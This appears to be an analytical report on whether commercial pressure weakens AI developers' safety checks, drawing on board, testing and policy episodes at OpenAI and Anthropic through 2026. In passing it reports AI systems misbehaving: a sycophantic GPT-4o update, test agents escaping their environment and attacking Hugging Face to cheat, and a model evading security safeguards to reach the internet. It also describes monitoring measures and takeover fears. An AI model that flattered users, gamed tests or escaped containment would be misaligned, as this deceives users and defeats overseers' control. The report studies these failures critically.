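*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and can revise their own.

One of the 24 risks in the survey was "competitive dynamics," in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. If companies and governments continued as they were, the experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that this risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. With practical, cost-effective measures, their estimate fell to 7 percent, one of the largest reductions for any risk. This may mean that the experts consider racing fairly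 easy to restrain, but the estimate also had more room to fall because it started high.

The experts thought developers of general-purpose AI should bear much of the responsibility for addressing nearly every risk, along with governments and standards bodies. They judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues conclude that developers have structural reasons not to act on their responsibility, which is the externality argument again. They didn't ask the experts whether commercial incentives weaken safety work, so the conclusion rests on economic theory and on written comments in which some experts mentioned race pressure. The experts also rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable to most risks, for instance through lawsuits and lost reputation, so they evidently didn't think developers escape the consequences altogether.

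The sample probably leans toward people who worry about AI. Some participants nominated themselves, and others were recommended by colleagues. Of the 826 people invited through trackable channels, 163 completed the survey. About 79 percent of the panel came from Europe or North America. Experts estimated the severity only of risks in their own field, and other research has found that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The 16.6 percent figure is therefore a better measure of concern among specialists than of the chance of disaster.

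Employees see launch pressure more directly than outside experts, but they may have reasons to keep quiet about it. The Safety Index's reviewers found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. They also judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had fallen short of their own policies in handling complaints. They criticized Meta most sharply, for enforcing an agreement that bars criticism of the company.

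### Other explanations for weaker promises

Commercial pressure is an obvious explanation for the retreat from pause commitments, but there are others. A company may learn that its first thresholds were badly chosen. It may simplify a public document while making its internal procedures stricter. Developers may also avoid detailed promises once regulators can fine them for breaking their own frameworks. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed framework to comply with California's law and left its existing policy voluntary. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive.

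xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. The timing is consistent with xAI rewriting its rules to fit its product, but also with the results having convinced xAI that the thresholds were too low. Without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell which happened.

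A stronger test would compare companies under different amounts of competitive pressure. If competition is what weakens safety frameworks, they should weaken most when a launch is close or a rival has pulled ahead, and companies that aren't competing should mostly keep their promises. None of these studies makes that comparison, and with only a dozen frameworks it would be hard to separate the effect of competition from everything else that changed in 2025 and 2026.

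The clauses about rivals are more direct evidence, because in them companies cite competitors' behavior as a reason to relax their safety commitments. But a company can respond to competitors without putting profit first. A developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals might think the world is safer if it stays at the frontier, and it would want the same clause as a developer that cares only about market share.

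## Decisions in which commercial pressure overrode or weakened a safety check

A company's published policies don't show what people inside it do when a safety check would delay or block a product. Four episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic between November 2023 and February 2026 are documented well enough to reconstruct. Commercial incentives could influence a different part of the process in each: who could block management, how much time was allowed for testing, how an ambiguous result was interpreted, and whether the company rewrote its own rule.

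These episodes are a skewed sample. Outsiders know about them because directors fired someone, testers talked to reporters, users complained or a company withdrew a public promise. They are unlikely to hear about a safety team that wins a two-week delay. The episodes can show how commercial pressure overrides or weakens a safety check, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

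In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to put its mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity ahead of the interests of investors in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary. They could also dismiss the chief executive, which no red team or safety team can do.

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave the public no example. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned the same day.

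The directors had legal control of OpenAI, but most of its value lay in its staff and in the money and computing power that Microsoft supplied. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Within three days of Altman's dismissal, it offered jobs to him, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Many of them also had a financial stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. On the night of November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

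The employees' threat to move to Microsoft was credible because they would have lost little by going. They would have kept the same colleagues, the same boss and access to the same supplier's computers. The nonprofit would still have controlled the company, but the company would have had almost no employees, and the research would have continued at Microsoft without a nonprofit board overseeing it, so even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to give in.

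OpenAI employees threatened to resign to protect the executive the board was trying to remove, though employees can also use that threat to hold a company to its safety promises.

Money doesn't explain all of this. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and the directors never told them what he had done wrong. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, signed the letter too. People who feared the company was about to collapse would have wanted Altman back even if they owned no shares.

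It is also unclear how much the directors were motivated by safety. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review in which it attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, safety was part of the dispute, because directors who rely on executives for information can't oversee a company if they don't trust what they are told. But the board had no failed test or dangerous model to point to. The episode is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI put profit ahead of a known danger, but much better evidence that a formal power to block management can fail when employees and investors oppose its use.

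Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reports that several prominent people left OpenAI after the crisis, including Jan Leike, its head of alignment, who had disagreed with the leadership over safety strategy.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic still give a formal say over the company to bodies other than ordinary shareholders. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release. The Foundation received about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, has the right to elect a majority of the directors.

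Employees of both companies own shares, and both companies depend on larger ones for computing power, so a board that dismissed a popular chief executive could face the same kind of revolt. Anthropic may soon have public shareholders to satisfy as well. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company has filed the registration document that American companies submit before selling shares to the public.

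### Testing time at OpenAI

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed its main safety tests into about a week to meet the date, and that staff had received invitations to the launch party before the tests were over. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

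In April 2025, people who had tested OpenAI's newer models made a similar complaint to the *Financial Times*. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes their account. GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023, but testers got only days to evaluate o3, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. They said that tests had become less thorough and had too few resources, and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

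City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved. Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons. According to Windows Central, OpenAI gave short deadlines to both its own safety staff and outside groups.

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that automation had made its evaluations faster, and its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI later wrote that it gives outside evaluators early versions of a model, and in some fields versions with fewer safeguards, so that they can measure its underlying capabilities. Some organizations could also read the model's reasoning. Early access lets testers start sooner, but further training can change a model after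 they have examined it.

How much the lost time matters depends on how long dangers take to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers need 30 days on average to discover a particular flaw and are equally likely to find it on any day they are still looking. The chance of finding it within t days is then

1 − e^(−t/30)

The chance of finding the flaw is then 18 percent in six days of testing and more than 99 percent in 180. If automation makes the search five times as fast, the six-day chance rises to 63 percent, but matching the old six months would require a thirtyfold speedup. Automated tests are also best at finding problems that someone already knows how to test for. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

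The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. That model was a large step beyond its predecessor, and OpenAI had to develop many of its tests from scratch. By 2025 the company was releasing models more often and could reuse earlier tests. The six months also covered the whole period of testing, whereas "days" describes how long particular testers had. The sources were anonymous, some may have had grievances, and they complained more about the process than about any specific danger OpenAI had missed in o3.

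Even so, competition is a more convincing explanation here than in the board crisis, because people involved in the tests cited it themselves. Managers set the launch date and could shorten the tests without breaking any rule, because OpenAI's framework did not prescribe a minimum testing time. Better automation let OpenAI test faster, but it doesn't explain why the company used the time it saved to launch earlier instead of running more tests.

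### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company reversed the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company decided to launch the update.

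The fault came partly from a change in training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People tend to reward answers that agree with them, so the new signal favored agreement and weakened the influence of the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also included several other changes. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought the combination had probably made the model too flattering.

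Before the launch, the people reviewing the update had four kinds of evidence:

- **Automated tests** of skills and behavior looked good, but none of those used to approve launches measured sycophancy.
- **Safety tests**, which could block a launch, mostly concerned harm by malicious users.
- **An A/B test**, in which a small number of users tried the new version, suggested that they liked it.
- **Expert testers**, who spend time talking to each new model, were divided. Some thought that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

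OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, but launched it because users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call."

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to help train the model and, among other measures, to judge it. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval whether or not its answers are good for users. The expert testers' assessments were the evidence most independent of those ratings, but OpenAI gave them less weight because they were subjective.

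It is hard to tell whether commercial pressure caused the mistake. OpenAI's account doesn't mention revenue or a rival, and postponing a routine update would have cost far less than postponing a new model. Managers in many organizations trust numbers over hunches, so an honest error explains the decision fairly well. Commercial incentives may still have influenced what OpenAI measured, because a company that depends on its users has more reason to measure closely what they enjoy than to check whether it harms them. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made this work part of its launch process.

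Once the problem was public, OpenAI acted quickly. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The speed fits the view that developers respond well to failures that embarrass them in front of customers. Anyone who used the product could see the fault, and repairing it took little effort.

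OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates. These changes address the gap in the evidence, but OpenAI's managers will still decide how much weight to give testers' vague doubts about a popular model. If the company cancelled a launch solely because of testers' concerns, that would be good evidence that the promise had made a difference.

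### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy assigned safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), to each level of dangerous capability. ASL-3 protects a model against misuse and theft by criminals and terrorists, among others. The company began applying it in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that its models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. ASL-4 was meant to protect models from theft by governments, but Anthropic never defined it in detail.

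Under version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could first approve temporary substitutes that gave the same assurance if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. If no substitute was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until the required security was in place. According to the policy, the harshest steps should rarely be necessary.

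Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with a narrower set of conditions.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to delay | Whenever a model needs safeguards that it can't provide or adequately replace | If it has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model, or if every competitor at that level can show strong safety measures |
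| Effect of careless rivals | Anthropic might lower its high standard | Anthropic keeps roughly its present safeguards and need not adopt stronger ones |
| Protection against theft by governments | Required once AI could dramatically speed up AI research | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| What it publishes | Summaries of its reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

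For now, "highly capable" means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic reaches that point well ahead of its rivals, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Under this promise, the most the company can lose is its lead, whereas under the old one it could have lost its place at the frontier.

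Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR devise the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewriting. He published a long personal defense of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no realistic way to have the matching safeguards ready by then without halting development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

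A finding that a model had crossed the capability threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and Karnofsky thought it would have brought the public little benefit. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the capabilities in question and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to be rid of the pressure.

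This is rare testimony from inside a developer, and it recalls the pollution audits in Gujarat, where auditors depended on the plants they measured. At Anthropic, the staff and executives who judged the capabilities worked for the company that would have to pause. Such judgments could be made more honest by removing the penalty, or by keeping it and giving the judgment to someone with no stake in the outcome. Version 3.0 mostly does the first, since it requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version.

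Karnofsky also gives evidence that the old policy had worked where its goals were achievable. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for biological and chemical weapons without a policy very like it. The work required many departments to cooperate, and it annoyed customers when filters blocked harmless requests. He says busy people helped because the goal was public and the leadership supported it. He doubts that the threat of a pause contributed much, since the policy had never made people sacrifice every other objective to safety. His account is evidence that internal mechanisms can change what a company does, and it suggests that they achieve most when compliance is burdensome but still compatible with staying in business.

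#### Rivals, politics and ambiguous tests

Anthropic publicly justified its decision by pointing to its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors kept going. Karnofsky goes further, denying that companies would all hold back if they could trust one another. He thinks some developers not far behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

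In its announcement, Anthropic gave three other reasons. First, tests for dangerous capabilities had given far more ambiguous results than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone.

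To illustrate the last point, Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which judged the highest of its own security levels, SL5, to be "currently not possible." But GovAI equates Anthropic's next required standard with SL4, one level lower. The quotation therefore doesn't show that meeting that standard was impossible, although Anthropic had said that its most advanced threshold might require stronger security.

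Anthropic also faced political pressure that month from the Pentagon, which wanted it to loosen its limits on military use of its models. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* presented the new policy as coming in the wake of that pressure. The timing suggests a link, but Karnofsky says he had been arguing for the change for about a year. The Pentagon dispute also concerned what customers could do with existing models, which the pause commitment didn't cover.

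The commercial and safety arguments are harder to separate because both favored continuing, and the people making the safety argument also had money at stake. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong objected that others had written at length about the decision without mentioning that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would become a billionaire when the company went public. Karnofsky would gain through his marriage to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These interests don't make the safety argument wrong, but people with a stake in a judgment tend to underestimate how much it sways them, as the experiments with accountants and their clients showed.

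#### The critics' reply

The policy's main critics complained that people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause. Few of them thought that Anthropic should pause merely because it had said it would. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cites Oliver Habryka, who says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had once dismissed a skeptic by replying that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that it should answer for having made the promise. In his view, a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time.

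Hubinger answered that he had said where the lines were but never that they couldn't move. Karnofsky pointed out that METR's original proposal included an escape clause that applied if reckless rivals pressed ahead, and that he had never presented a voluntary pause as the main goal. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving a stronger impression, but was surprised that people could offer so few specific examples of who had promised what, or of important decisions that had depended on those promises.

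The critics are right about the change itself. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 extended the exception to cases where any rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 made restraint depend on favorable conditions from the start. Anthropic wrote that no responsible developer had yet had to stop while careless ones continued. It expected that situation to arise, and it gave up its promise before the promise had required it to pause.

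GovAI's reviewers initially disliked the change but came to support it on balance. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. If it had retained the promise and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The reviewers thought an open admission was better. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause much less alarm than a halt. Chris Painter, METR's director, warned in comments reported by Engadget that without a clear line, a company could justify one small step after another without noticing the growing danger.

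Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance rather than quietly amending the policy just before a release. But he concludes that the company now offers only statements of intent, and that outsiders have to decide whether to trust its leaders.

#### The document written for California

Anthropic's separate document for California, the Frontier Compliance Framework, describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of AI models that sabotage people's work or escape their control. It covers some risks that the voluntary policy no longer does, since version 3.0 of that policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks and no longer mentions cyberattacks.

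Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause more easily because the promise was in its voluntary policy and not in the separate framework that California's law obliges it to follow, so no regulator had to agree to the change. A company can reasonably keep the two documents separate so that it can make more ambitious commitments where breaking them carries no fines, but it can also drop those commitments whenever it wants.

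#### A pause without a promise

Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would keep releasing models almost regardless of the safeguards available, and promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. On November 30, 2026, nine months after the company dropped its commitment, Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

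The pause applies to releases, whereas the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop training as well. Amodei (2026) now wants to slow AI development, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he still calls a halt to it "both infeasible and undesirable." At the beginning of December, the pause was only days old, too recent to tell whether it would meet Mowshowitz's test.

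## Decisions in which developers accepted a commercial cost for safety

During the year that ended with Anthropic's pause on releases, AI developers several times turned down money, limited who could use a model or delayed one. These decisions are the best evidence against the strong claim that internal safety mechanisms cannot change what a company does, but a decision counts as such evidence only if an internal mechanism helped cause it. A company may also give up money because its leaders have strong convictions, want to protect its reputation or fear a new law, and it might then have made the same choice without a red team or a safety framework.

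### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the department asked to use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. On February 27, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement the same night.

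Anthropic sued, and on March 26 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated illegally against the company for speaking out. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which the Pentagon had issued under a different law.

The contract's full value is less than 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026, which 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, puts at more than $11.5 billion. The Pentagon had threatened in advance to apply the supply-chain label, which could have cost Anthropic much more than losing the contract, so the company's leaders took a real risk.

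Fear of regulation can't explain Anthropic's refusal, because the government wanted the company to agree. Reputation may have played a part, although Anthropic could hardly have counted on Claude becoming the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store the next day. The two limits came from the company's rules for customers, and its executives chose to defend them without a safety test forcing them to. Amodei's argument that current models were too unreliable to control weapons alone was about safety, but his objection to surveillance concerned civil liberties. The dispute is good evidence that a developer's leaders will sometimes put a principle ahead of revenue. It is much weaker evidence that safety teams and frameworks can make them do so, especially since Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in the same week.

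### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, in part because the model had found and exploited previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers during internal testing. When it announced the model on April 7, 2026, the company limited access to a group of large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

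Anthropic offered these organizations up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos. If the credits are valued at list price, they cost the company less than that, because it charges more than it spends on computing. The larger cost, whose size is unknown, was the revenue Anthropic would have earned by selling its best model to everyone. But Mythos was expensive to run, so the company might have had to ration access anyway.

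The decision contradicts the strong claim, because tests changed who could buy the model, but it fits the weak claim quite well. A wave of cyberattacks made with Claude would have harmed Anthropic's own customers and business partners, and investigators might have traced it to the company. Anthropic therefore stood to bear a larger share of this harm than of many other harms its safety framework covers.

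### What the Hugging Face incident changed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to try to cheat on the test. OpenAI hadn't asked them to attack anyone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic also acknowledged accidentally breaching outside systems during tests, and that Meta disclosed an intrusion by one of its models on August 5.

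In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive notes that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and caused minimal economic loss (Amodei, 2026). If developers responded only to harm they had to pay for, the incident should have changed very little.

OpenAI increased its spending on monitoring when it began to monitor all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. The new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. According to Liu, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, with large differences between tasks. This continuing expense takes up scarce chips that OpenAI could otherwise use for research.

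OpenAI attributed its later slowdown to the incident and to worrying test results, and Amodei gave the incident and the accelerating pace of AI research as his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Neither mentioned lost business. Customers may have asked hard questions in private, but there is little sign that they forced either company to act.

The political risk grew quickly. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded to the incident by seeking to add new rules on containing models to a major AI bill. By September, with congressional elections weeks away, legislators were asking the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced models.

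A threat like this can make a delay profitable even if the developer's share of the harm stays the same. Suppose that waiting lowers the chance of a political crackdown by a, and that a crackdown would cost the company L. Leaving aside the cost of broken promises, the company waits when

s × d × H + a × L > G

The developer in the earlier example releases because waiting would save it only $75 million and cost it $300 million. If a crackdown would cost it $10 billion (an invented figure) and a voluntary delay makes a crackdown 3 percentage points less likely, waiting saves it another $300 million on average, and the company delays. The safety team's findings are the same in both cases. This makes the restraint of late 2026 hard to interpret, because nearly all of it came after the political risk had risen.

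### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI's decision to slow work on Astra in August 2026 is the best evidence that a written framework can slow a model's development. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has required safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra and stopped any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were ready, as the framework required. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed "a little longer to do this safely," but hopefully not too long.

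Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes it as a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources toward safety. OpenAI had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Some of this work had restarted by the time of the announcement, but the company's largest planned run was still on hold. In an interview quoted in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal."

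The delay came at a bad time for OpenAI's finances. Its revenue had risen 18 percent to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some shareholders were disappointed that it was falling behind Anthropic. OpenAI was taking in about $1 billion in revenue every two weeks, but the pause cost it much less than that in the short run because customers kept paying for existing products. Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones. By mid-November the public could use a version of Astra.

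OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as the reasons for the training pause. The first restrictions, on August 7, are easier to attribute to the framework because they followed from tests of a model not involved in the incident. But executives could have rejected the safety group's advice, and they made their decision about two weeks after the incident became public.

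In February, OpenAI interpreted an unclear rule in its own favor when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In August, it applied the same framework much more strictly and treated an uncertain test result as a reason to stop work. The more serious danger in August may fully explain the difference, but OpenAI had also come under public scrutiny by then, which makes the timing look important.

Some online commenters suspected that the pause was marketing, or that OpenAI was using safety to excuse a disappointing training run. Outsiders can't easily rule out either possibility. In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, which makes the safety explanation more plausible, although the company again made the assessment itself.

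### September 12, 2026

Anthropic also faced growing pressure from inside the company. Trent (2026) recounts in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in early September and said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 percent.

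On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published his essay. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that in six to twelve months a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet. He wanted developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei proposed three steps:

- **Evaluators:** each developer gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
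- **Democratic countries:** their developers agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent such agreements.
- **The rest of the world:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Only the first was a commitment, and it did not slow anything by itself. Amodei hoped that coordination would allow more time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage." If all the companies slow equally, none of them falls behind. This is a sensible answer to the collective action problem, but it means a company could support the plan without being willing to lose money for safety.

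*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the response that day. Elon Musk, who heads the company formerly called xAI and had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote within about an hour that "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that developers needed to "pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Google DeepMind's Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman's version was mild. He supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean ending innovation (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

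In Askell and colleagues' model, such statements could make restraint more likely by leading each company to think its rivals are more likely to be careful. But none of the endorsements committed a company to a particular delay, so a company that intended to keep racing could have made the same statement.

Altman made a more concrete concession in an interview released that same Saturday, when he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. OpenAI was losing $12.3 billion a quarter and could have used the money. Altman's explanation is plausible, since public shareholders would have added to the pressure to launch products. But the company also had a good financial reason to wait, because investors were already comparing it unfavorably with Anthropic and the offering might have gone badly.

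#### Doubts about the motives

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading its rivals and preparing its own share offering when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A leader loses less than its rivals from rules that preserve the current ranking. Trent similarly objects, comparing the proposal to a moat that protects Anthropic's position.

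David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, as a test of their sincerity. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture," or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture here means getting the government to write rules that favor the companies it regulates.

The challenge is partly fair, because a company that fears catastrophe should be willing to accept some commercial cost to prevent it. But refusing to slow down before its competitors do doesn't prove bad faith. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm with a small lead loses by slowing first. A sincere company in that position would ask for common rules, as Amodei did, and so would an insincere one that wanted to hold back its competitors.

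#### How far the lead over China allows a slowdown

Sacks and others also argued that American restraint would let Chinese developers catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that democratic countries can slow down only as much as their companies' lead over companies in authoritarian countries, chiefly China, allows. If they slow down more than that, he argued, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. He therefore wants talks with China, but also continued export controls.

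This limit creates a problem for Amodei's plan. He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. If the American lead is shorter than that, US companies cannot gain that much time unless China also slows down or export controls lengthen the lead. Nobody can measure the lead exactly, so a developer that wants to speed up can always argue that the lead has become too small. The clauses in safety frameworks that deal with rivals have the same weakness.

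Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Competition with China is therefore a stronger objection to a long halt than to delays of a few weeks, which are all that American developers have accepted so far.

### What the companies did next

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed down again in September, delaying training of its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. This failure led directly to the delay, though OpenAI had also just publicly promised to put safety first.

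Anthropic's largest steps became public on November 30. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It had also paused general releases and put off the full internal use of a frontier model. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't measure how serious those issues were, but it suggests that the usual pace of work had left many problems unfixed.

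The company also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. If major releases come about 110 days apart, as Gomez and colleagues estimate, 14 days is about an eighth of the interval, and 60 to 90 days is more than half. Anthropic can still sell the model during the wait, so the rule slows its research more than it reduces its revenue. Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

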